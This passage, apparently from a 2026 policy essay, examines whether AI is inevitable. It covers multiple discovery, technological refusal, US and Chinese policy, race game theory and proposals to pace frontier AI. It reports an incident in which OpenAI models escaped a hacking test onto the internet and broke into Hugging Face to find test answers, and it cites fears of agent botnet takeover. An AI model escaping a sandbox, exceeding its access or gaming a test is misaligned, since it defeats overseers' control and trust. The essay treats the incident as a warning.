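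Counting ties can also understate how likely a discovery was. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a theoretical computer science blog post, models the arrival of mathematical proofs and counts a second proof as independent only if it comes before news of the first has spread. If an average of λ other researchers would find the proof in a period T, and news takes a time u to spread, the expected number of independent rivals is λu/T. Suppose that an average of five others would find a proof within ten years. If news takes a year to spread, there is a 39% chance of a tie. If it takes a week, the chance is about 1%. Faster news makes ties rarer, but the chance that nobody else would have found the proof within the ten years is 0.7% in both cases.

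Simultaneous invention also does not show that inventions follow quickly once they become possible. (Roughly) Daily quotes Potter on the maser, the forerunner of the laser, whose scientific and technical ingredients were available for decades before the American physicist Charles Townes combined them. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov had the same idea in the Soviet Union at about the same time, and shared a Nobel Prize with Townes. Potter suspects that such delays are common. If so, the two years between available hardware and GPT-4 look like one favourable example.

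People can plainly see that advanced AI will matter, and many well-funded teams are trying to develop it. If it is possible, the evidence on multiple discovery makes it likely that somebody will build it unless something stops them all. That evidence gives much weaker support to the broader claim that technology as a whole develops in one fixed way.

### Societies cut off from one another

Luke Drago, whose company Workshop Labs sells a rival approach to AI, gives the most detailed answer to Mechanize in *Technocalvinism*. He names the doctrine after John Calvin's belief that God decides who will be saved before they are born. He starts with the Aztecs. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. The Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. Some historians attribute the absence of wheeled transport to a lack of suitable draught animals,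 but Drago replies that people can push a handcart or a wheelbarrow.

The wheel is a bad example for Barnett and colleagues, who list it among the things that separate civilisations developed independently. People in the Old World had wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BCE, and the Americas still had none when Cortés landed some 5,000 years later. Barnett and colleagues' list of Aztec achievements has the further problem that the Maya and Europeans found many of the same things in a different order. The Maya used a zero centuries before Europeans did, although Europeans had been driving carts for thousands of years and the Maya had none.

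Drago also cites technologies that people had and lost. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BCE, and nobody made anything as complex again until about the fourteenth century CE. Roman concrete disappeared for nearly two millennia. Barnett and colleagues could answer, correctly, that people eventually regained these abilities, but those who lived in the intervening centuries might reasonably have cared about the delay.

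Modern science provides a cleaner test, because wars have twice divided it. Clancy describes research by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger on the First World War, when scientists' citations of work from the enemy side fell by 85%. They compared the titles of papers and found that the topics studied on the two sides drifted further apart each year until the war ended. During the longer Cold War, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov and his students built up areas of mathematics in which Americans did far less than the size of their profession would suggest. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis asked a Soviet colleague for help with a problem that had stumped him for twenty years, and found that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. If the technology tree alone determined what people discovered, separating equally capable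 communities would have changed their research very little.

A problem also often has more than one good solution. Heilbroner quotes a count by S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, of 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive, and 20 or 30 ways to control birth. He uses it to show that inventions arrive in clusters, so their timing is not random. The count also shows that people who want to fly can choose among several means.

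Barnett and colleagues compare technology with evolution, which produced similar camera-like eyes in vertebrates and in octopuses and squid. Drago replies that spiders have eight eyes and that species survive in many different ways. Language is a better counterexample, because as far as anyone knows it evolved in its full form only once. Some traits evolved repeatedly and others only once, so the example of eyes doesn't show which pattern a given technology will follow.

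### What people have managed to refuse

Mechanize's case is strongest on competition, and nuclear weapons are its best example. No treaty stopped the Soviet Union, China or later North Korea from building them. The bomb was probably bound to be built somewhere, but restraint greatly limited how many countries built it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has also fallen, from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000.

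Encryption is a poorer guide. Governments could not contain it because anybody could copy the software and run it on an ordinary computer. The comparison is fair for AI models already released to the public, but weak for training the most capable new ones, which takes huge numbers of specialised chips that very few companies can make. Physical secrets have lasted far longer than the controls on encryption did. China kept silk-making out of Europe until about 552 CE, more than six centuries after silk began to travel west in quantity, although silk was very valuable and people knew it could be made.

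Most governments gave up biological weapons, which seems to count against the claim that technology cannot be chosen. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, when the United States already had nuclear weapons and many of its officials doubted that germs were much use in battle. This fits Mechanize's rule, because the weapons offered no overwhelming advantage. But the government had run the programme since 1943 and for most of that time evidently thought the weapons worth having, so the judgment that they were unimportant may come from hindsight.

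Drago's main charge is that the rule is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say that any technology people have held back must not have been decisive. This is slightly too strong, since someone could estimate a technology's advantage before seeing whether a ban on it holds, and then count the results. Barnett and colleagues instead chose their cases knowing how each one ended.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts had already collected counterexamples in a 2022 essay on slowing AI. They include fracking, geoengineering, gene drives (which spread a genetic change through a wild population), and the genetic modification of humans. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Her most striking example is a US regulation that, from the late 1970s until the mid-2000s, blocked work on vaccines against group A streptococcus,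 a bacterium that kills about half a million people a year.

Few of these cases refute Mechanize's rule, because most of the technologies would bring benefits slowly or have substitutes. But they show that a large benefit to humanity is not enough to make a technology unstoppable. The vaccine would have saved many lives but would not have let one company or army defeat another. The rule depends on who gains and how fast, and it is no reason to expect competition to deliver the most valuable technologies first.

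Human cloning is the case that Barnett and colleagues take most seriously. They accept that it appears to be a genuine counterexample, but reply that cloning would take decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago. The first point is good, because a country that cloned its best scientists would have to wait at least twenty years for the clones to finish their education, and would probably find that genes were only part of what made the originals good. The second point counts against them, because scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996. People have therefore refused for thirty years to pursue something that many experts thought was within reach, and most people who want to slow AI would welcome a delay that long.

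Barnett and colleagues say that people can restrain a technology when a good substitute is available, but people can also choose to create the substitute. Drago, like Buterin, cites renewable energy, which became able to compete with fossil fuels only after decades of support. Drago exaggerates slightly when he says that renewables supply close to half of all electricity, since the world's share is about a third, but his point still holds.

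### Whether full automation qualifies

The cleaning robot example is a good argument about scale. If each machine needs a person beside it, the number of people limits how much work the machines can do. Removing the person removes that limit, which gives companies a powerful reason to try. It doesn't follow that they will automate every job. Barnett and colleagues write that a machine could, in principle, perform any task, but a company also needs the machine to be cheaper than a person with good tools, even after counting the cost of its mistakes.

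The pressure from rivals also differs between jobs. A country that insisted on human programmers would lose business to countries that did not, because software crosses borders easily. A country that insisted on human teachers and judges would pay more for schools and courts, but it would not lose that work to other countries. It might grow poorer than its neighbours, as countries already do when they choose shorter working hours. The prediction that most work that crosses borders will be automated is therefore much easier to defend than the prediction that all work will be.

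Drago thinks AI that assists people could compete with AI that replaces them. He proposes models that learn one person's values and knowledge and work only for that person, smaller models that people can run on their own equipment, and superhuman tools for narrow fields, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. He expects many workers who fear for their jobs to buy such tools, and he thinks having so many customers will help the makers improve them quickly.

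Part of this argument rested on the state of the technology in 2025, when AI agents were unreliable and assistants were already useful. The advantage of assistants shrinks as agents become more reliable. Drago also concedes that his market would become much less attractive if ordinary people lost their purchasing power, so he wants the work to start before mass automation. He argues that the alternative is worth trying but does not claim to know that it will win.

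### If delay is trivial, so is haste

Barnett and colleagues treat delay as a minor qualification, since barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Yet their closing argument is entirely about timing. They want automation sooner because it could bring medical cures that would greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today. If automation arriving ten years earlier would save many lives, whoever can change the date has an important decision to make. This contradicts their view that delay is minor, which would leave no reason to hurry or to join Mechanize.

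Because it matters when a technology arrives, its inevitability does not settle what to do. Everyone dies eventually, but the date still matters. Whether a later arrival would be better or worse depends on how much the delay would reduce the risks, as it did with Andreessen's charge of murder, and the tech tree has no bearing on that.

Barnett, who co-wrote the essay, has himself given a reason for caution. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence level at about one in three within 20 years, and two in three within 100. Barnett expects people to live on other income, such as investments and government support, and other writing from Mechanize argues that rich societies already redistribute a great deal. But in the same article he conceded that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, in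 which case the technology could well be bad for them. The essay leaves this out. Somebody who believed those odds would have good reason to want institutions ready before the technology arrived, even if its arrival was certain.

Mechanize earns money from automation and Drago's company from the alternative, so each side profits if readers accept its account of history. This is a reason to check their examples, but it doesn't refute either argument. Drago also argues that Mechanize is recruiting from a small pool of talent, so it needs engineers to believe that refusing to join would make no difference.

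The belief that technology cannot be chosen is nearly true for a single engineer. If ten independent teams are trying to build something, each with a success rate of 10% a year, the expected wait is one year. If one team gives up, the wait rises to 1.11 years, a delay of about six weeks. If five give up, it rises to two years, and if nine do, to ten years. If all ten give up, nobody builds it. Barnett and colleagues present one team's choice as humanity's. Merton's warning was about the same arithmetic, since a discovery that is almost certain when many people pursue it may take a very long time when few do.

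Some critics of the essay answer that influence is far less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, so a few people at the right moment can change the course of history. They cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov may have prevented a nuclear war, though his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate. The case is good evidence that one person can matter enormously, but Petrov had no effect on which weapons existed.

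Nuclear power is a better case. Around 1950 Hyman Rickover of the US Navy chose reactors cooled by pressurised water for submarines. The first full-scale American civilian power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, used the same type, as do most of the world's power reactors today. Britain meanwhile built reactors cooled by gas, so a different design was available. A small group choosing a reactor for submarines set the form of the technology for decades.

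Drago similarly thinks that developers' choices brought general AI decades closer. Google published its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping the idea secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit with pledges from donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although few people there expected it to succeed. Nobody can measure how much these choices sped up progress, and the evidence on obviously valuable ideas suggests that other companies would have made many of the same advances. But even a shift of five years would be large compared with the differences between the dates now in dispute.

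### Which kinds of inevitability remain

The claim that a technology will arrive at all is defensible in Bostrom's conditional form. If research continues, people will probably reach capabilities that are possible, clearly valuable and widely sought, and AI able to do most jobs is a strong candidate. This depends on research continuing. Stopping everybody would take an agreement far stricter than any that now exists, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests this would be extremely hard where the technology offers a military advantage. There have been too few serious attempts to tell whether it is impossible or only very difficult.

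The claim that a technology will arrive at a set time is wrong. The maser's ingredients were available for decades before anyone built one, wheeled transport arrived thousands of years later in the Western Hemisphere than in the Eastern, and refusal has so far prevented human cloning for thirty years. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay is possible but dispute its importance.

People can choose the details of a technology's form, but its broad outline is partly fixed. As Heilbroner said, any society that wants heavy machines to do its work must first learn to make metal parts that fit. Any society with useful AI will face pressure to let it work without supervision. Within those limits, people chose among several kinds of nuclear reactor, and they can choose how to divide effort between tools that assist workers and machines that replace them.

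Multiple discovery undermines any claim that a particular party is bound to make a discovery first. If Hall had never found his process, the world would still have had Héroult's. A company is likewise replaceable, which weakens both its claim that the future depends on it and the charge that its work alone is responsible. Stopping one laboratory also achieves little while the others continue, so governments would have to consider how many they could persuade to stop together.

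## Inevitability and the AI race in American and Chinese policy

The belief that nobody can stop AI might lead an engineer to take a job at Mechanize or a legislator not to propose a law. If enough legislators think that way, the belief comes true.

### The Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for this belief in six US Senate subcommittee hearings on the "Oversight of AI", held in 2023 and 2024. Over about 15 hours, 21 witnesses discussed subjects from general rules for AI to journalism and faked election videos. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages of one to six lines from their testimony by theme. Leach found three recurring ideas: AI will bring enormous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies that build it are serving American values.

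Leach found that industry witnesses often presented AI as unavoidable and argued that laws to limit its spread were therefore neither possible nor desirable. William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public and software can be sent anywhere instantly. Sam Altman said that OpenAI could either give people time to get used to the technology or build a very powerful system in secret and then release it. Leach points out that Altman did not mention the option of not building it.

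The evidence for this theme is weaker than the claim. Leach gives no count of how often witnesses called AI inevitable, and concedes that Altman never did so explicitly. Dally was talking about software that already existed, and his point, like the comparison with encryption, is much weaker for new models. Leach also says the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In one place she counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but her list of all 21 witnesses classifies only eight as purely industry. Several others with industry ties, such as the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, came to warn about the technology. Senators also did not always learn the idea of inevitability from companies. Cory Booker, a Democrat, said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, four months before Dally used the same metaphor.

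Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, is the clearest case of a senator reasoning from inevitability. In March 2023 an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and two of its signatories, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified at the second hearing. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", because companies were in a gold rush with no rules and almost no one to enforce the law.

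Blumenthal's forecast that AI development would not pause was right. But it was a circular reason for Congress not to require a pause, because the forecast depended on an absence of rules that Congress could change. Leach goes too far in concluding that Blumenthal was unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the power of its makers. Two months after the hearing, he and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed that developers of the most sophisticated models should need a licence from an independent body, and Altman had himself asked for a licensing agency. Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to rule out a pause but not other regulation, though Congress did not pass the proposal.

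Leach chose to hold hearings early because the political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that people have the most choice about a technology when it first appears, before investment and habit have fixed its form. If Winner is right, legislators who assume too early that nothing can be done give up their best opportunity to shape it.

Leach also noticed a contradiction in how industry witnesses described AI, which they called unstoppable but also so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might make it stagnate. Both claims can be true if AI is certain to be developed somewhere but America could easily lose its lead. The White House adopted this version of the argument.

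### Vance, the Action Plan and Trump

In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He said that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. Vance did not call AI unstoppable, a claim that would have contradicted his warning about regulation.

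Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, argue that Vance's close ties to investors such as Marc Andreessen helped to make that risk central to American policy. Vance's Paris speech suggests the opposite. He and Andreessen both dismiss such fears, and Vance's position is close to effective accelerationism. The reviewers have a stronger basis for their broader criticism that few of the papers consider the infrastructure, companies and politics on which any future AI would depend.

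In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) lists the plan's three pillars as faster innovation, American infrastructure and leadership in international AI diplomacy. The plan's introduction describes a race for global dominance, in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. To speed up innovation, the plan asks federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend money. But it also calls for research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and for testing the most advanced models for national security risks.

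President Trump launched the plan by saying that America had started the AI race and promising that it would win, a statement the White House posted on its website. In the same speech, according to The Spectator's *Trump gives the government to the machines*, he said of AI that "it just popped out of the air and here we are", which leaves out everyone whose decisions produced it. By November 2026 he was telling Asian and Pacific leaders that Americans had invented it, giving one country all the credit.

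Trump's complaint about rules has been more consistent. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025) reports his warning that separate state laws could let China overtake America, and his call for a single federal standard. He signed an order to that end the next month. Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control* quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as saying at the signing that the AI race winner's values, either China's surveillance or America's free speech, would "affect all of AI". Cruz argued that light regulation was why the American economy, about the same size as Europe's in 1993, had become more than 50% larger. Part of that gap comes from faster population growth and a strong dollar.

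In September 2026 Trump told reporters in Dublin that he worried about ceding the lead to China and that winning would itself help deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Nine days later he told the United Nations that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, according to Stan's *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026). The new name covers AI in general, whereas Altman and the singularitarians use the term for machines that surpass people at everything.

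On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", and said that America opposed any "globalist regulation" of it, according to The Standard's *Trump says US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI*. He then met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. The next day he told reporters in Washington that the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", so he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules written by many countries but not to an agreement between two.

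### Will come, will come to China first, so go easy

American officials treat three claims as one, though each needs its own evidence. They say that AI will come whatever anyone does, that China will get it first if America slows down, and that American rules must therefore be light.

AI will probably arrive somewhere as long as research continues, but the date is open, and American policy assumes that governments can change it and can influence where their own companies build. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China to slow Chinese AI. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none, though China would then make its own. He also promised to penalise American companies that built data centres abroad.

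Whether China will win the AI race depends on how long America's lead is and how much a given rule would shorten it. Suppose America is six months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. A rule that slowed American progress by 10% would eliminate the lead in five years, and one that slowed progress by 50% would do so in one year. Officials who warn that regulation will lose the race rarely say which kind of rule they mean.

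The American lead does seem to be short. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), an essay Zhou Li (周力, 2026) published in September, cites a ranking of 189 models by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came fourth, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Rankings of released models make the gap look smaller than it is, because American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. The language of a race also appears in Chinese writing, and Zhou writes that every major country treats AI as the key to the commanding heights of future development.

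The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from the existence of a race to the need for light rules. Some rules would protect the American lead, such as a requirement that companies guard their models against theft, and others, such as a rule on faked election videos, would hardly affect it. The officials and witnesses who make the argument disagree about Chinese regulation. Trump said that China could gain ground through lighter barriers, but Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned the Senate subcommittee against copying China's heavy, state-driven regulation. China has required companies to submit public chatbots for security review since 2023. Its companies have been catching up anyway, though they might have done so faster without the reviews.

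Trump's claim that winning the AI race helps to deal with the risks could be true. A country that is two years ahead can spend one year making its systems safe and still be first. But this works only if the country uses its lead for safety, and a leader who regards every delay as a defeat won't do that.

### Qiushi's warning

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion", *zhineng baofa*, can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence,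 as the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) points out in *Trump on superintelligence*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their hacking skills, had broken out onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for material about the test. A commentary on *Qiushi*'s website by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market, criticised Europe for regulating too strictly, and concluded that the solution was to govern AI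 faster, not to refuse it. In September The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers in Beijing had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic were warning about.

Qing Yuan's proposals are milder than the danger the essay describes. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI always stays under human control. Xi had asked for the same things in July in nearly the same words, so the remedies are official policy even if the sentence about human survival is only the journal's view. China's economic planning agency had said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. For international work, Qing recommends building trust by starting with less sensitive subjects such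 as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is reasonable when the two sides trust each other so little, but slow as a response to a threat to human survival.

Qing also holds a version of the inevitability view, and does not ask anybody to slow down. Qing ends the essay by asking whether to suffer the technological revolution passively or go along with its wave, and answers that people must stand on the right side of history and ride AI like a fine horse. In this view, the arrival of AI is settled and people decide how well they steer it. Schwab told business leaders something similar in 2016. Vance and Qing disagree much more about rules than about whether the technology is coming.

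### What the midterms changed

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January. KJZZ reports that voters of both parties had shown they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. Trump answered that communities should make the companies pay, "but take advantage. Don't shut them off." His request assumes that communities can shut data centres off. Data centres need land, power and permits, and local governments control many of these.

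Some of the winners reject Blumenthal's 2023 reasoning. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang asked the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable and to discuss more than how to make it safe, though his essay's title, "Superintelligence is Arriving", still reflected some of that assumption.

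The election gives the Democrats the power to hold hearings and choose which bills come to a vote, but Trump can veto any bill they pass, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of each house. The Democrats also ran the Senate during the hearings that Leach studied, and no general AI law followed. The larger change is that politicians who talk about stopping AI now have evidence that some voters want them to.

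### The race as a game

The argument from competition is easiest to examine as a game between two countries, each of which either restrains its AI development or races. In this version a country does best by racing alone. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a simple model of the AI race, if China holds back, America scores 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America scores 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. America does better by racing in both cases, and so does China, so both race and score 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the real AI race is one, a promise of restraint is worth little, because each side would gain by breaking it.

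Now suppose that the danger is shared. The country that races alone may build something it cannot control, and this cuts its payoff from 4 to 2:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side still does best to race if it expects the other to race, but it now does best to hold back if it expects the other to hold back. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects. If America thinks there is a probability p that China will hold back, its expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Restraint is better when p is above one half. Two governments that both want mutual restraint will therefore race anyway if each thinks the other probably will.

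Disaster need not be likely for the payoff to drop from 4 to 2. If losing control counts as −16 for both countries, a 10% chance of it is enough, since 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2. The same chance lowers the payoffs to −0.7 each if both countries race, and to −1.6 for a country that holds back while the other races. The pattern still holds, because a country whose rival races does better by racing too. But if the chance rises to 20% when both race, each gets −2.4. Holding back is then better even when the rival races, because joining in adds more danger than advantage.

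All this assumes that the countries choose only once. If they choose again every year, and each can see what the other did, then even in the prisoner's dilemma a country that cheats gets 4 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards, while sticking to restraint brings 3 a year. After two years the cheat has 5 instead of 6. Cheating is the better choice only if nobody notices, or if one year's lead is enough to win for good. Trump seems to believe the latter. According to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Трамп назвал микрочип самым мощным оружием в мире* ("Trump Called the Microchip the Most Powerful Weapon in the World"), he told reporters that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins.

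### Which game the governments are playing

Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) said before Trump and Xi met in May that each government wanted to stop the other from turning AI tools against it and to keep rogue systems from getting loose. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* credits the meeting with starting to build institutions to address these shared weaknesses. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in September to set up the channel, which The Standard describes as a line for urgent messages about AI incidents. After the November talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA found no written statement that mentioned this.

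These agreements fit the second game, but they also cover subjects on which a country would gain little by racing alone. It gains almost nothing from a rival's runaway program or from letting a machine start a war by mistake. The promise about military decisions also required little of America, because a directive that Trump signed in June already held commanders accountable for the use of AI. Neither government has agreed to limit how capable its models become, and both still behave as if a country that races alone on capability gets a payoff of 4.

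The September summit shows how hard it is for leaders to judge each other. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards that day to keep AI under human control. Trump was wrong if he meant that Xi wanted no guardrails, but he may have been right if he meant that neither of them wanted to slow down.

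Xi's call for safeguards, like *Qiushi*'s warning, is weak evidence about what China will do. In both games a country that intends to race does better if its rival holds back, with a payoff of 4 or 2 instead of 1, so China would make reassuring statements whether or not it intended to race. It has a further motive because it is behind and would gain from rules that slowed the leader more. Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations.

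Such pressure makes racing slower and more expensive for China, which should make restraint more attractive, but it also looks like racing. Qing Yuan complains that repeated export controls by "individual countries" have destroyed trust and blocked cooperation on military AI, and a Chinese leader who sees the controls as an attempt to win will think American restraint less likely. McGuire's policy is right if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but if the danger is shared, it could bring about the outcome it is meant to prevent.

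In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), analysts saw both a shared danger and continuing competition, and both are probably real. The weight of each depends on how likely leaders think the winner of the race is to lose control, and Trump's view of that risk changed noticeably between his remarks in Dublin in September and his "too super" remark in November. Either side would learn much about the other's intentions only from acts that require sacrifice, such as letting foreign inspectors count the chips in a data centre.

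## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI

While governments continued to describe AI as a race, many of the people building it began asking for a way to slow it down. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast the most capable AI systems improve. The signers, who included chief executives and chief scientists, asked the American government to support international work on technical tools and rules for setting the speed of the most advanced "automated AI development", in which AI helps to build AI. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day and counted 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. The total had passed 1,200 by the next day, according to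 Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

The signers did not ask for a stop or even a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they went to the government because they believed no single company or country could slow AI development alone. OpenAI backed the statement as a company. In its endorsement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it predicted that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The signers wanted the means of slowing AI to be in place before anyone decided whether to use them. That makes sense, because governments might need years to agree on inspections, but it also meant that a company could sign without changing anything it did.

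### From the letter to a speed limit

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had written that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for, according to Scientific American. The company suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range missiles, but gave few specifics.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the slowdown should start now, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was his alarm at the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better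 aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Amodei also explained why he had seen little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023. He argued that the models of that time were too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study how such behaviour goes wrong. He believed that they now could, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument about laboratory research, but a weaker one about laws, inspections and public debate, which could have started without capable models and would have benefited from three more years.

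His plan had three steps:

1. Each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk's endorsement was the words "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. President Trump refused, and the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The companies had agreed to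 the one step they could take without the US and Chinese governments, which rejected the others.

In November, Alexandr Wang's appeal to stop treating superintelligence as inevitable widened the argument to whether to build it at all. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He leaves open how fast and how carefully to build AI, but treats its arrival as settled.

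The second essay outlines a law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026) lists its elements in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, as well as when they released it. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies as bank supervisors do. A waiting period would limit recursive self-improvement. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety.

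### What a waiting period does

The proposed speed limit would make a company that had trained a significantly more capable model wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* links the shorter wait to pressure from investors. Amodei has said that the company may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

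Engineers can go on using the previous model during the wait, so a company loses only the improvement the new model would have brought. Suppose that a new model makes research 10% faster. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would have taken 12.7 with the new one, so a 14-day wait sets research back 1.3 days. A 90-day wait sets it back about eight. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the same waits set it back seven days and 45 days. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model is a modest improvement, but much more once models start to improve quickly, which is when Amodei most wants it to work.

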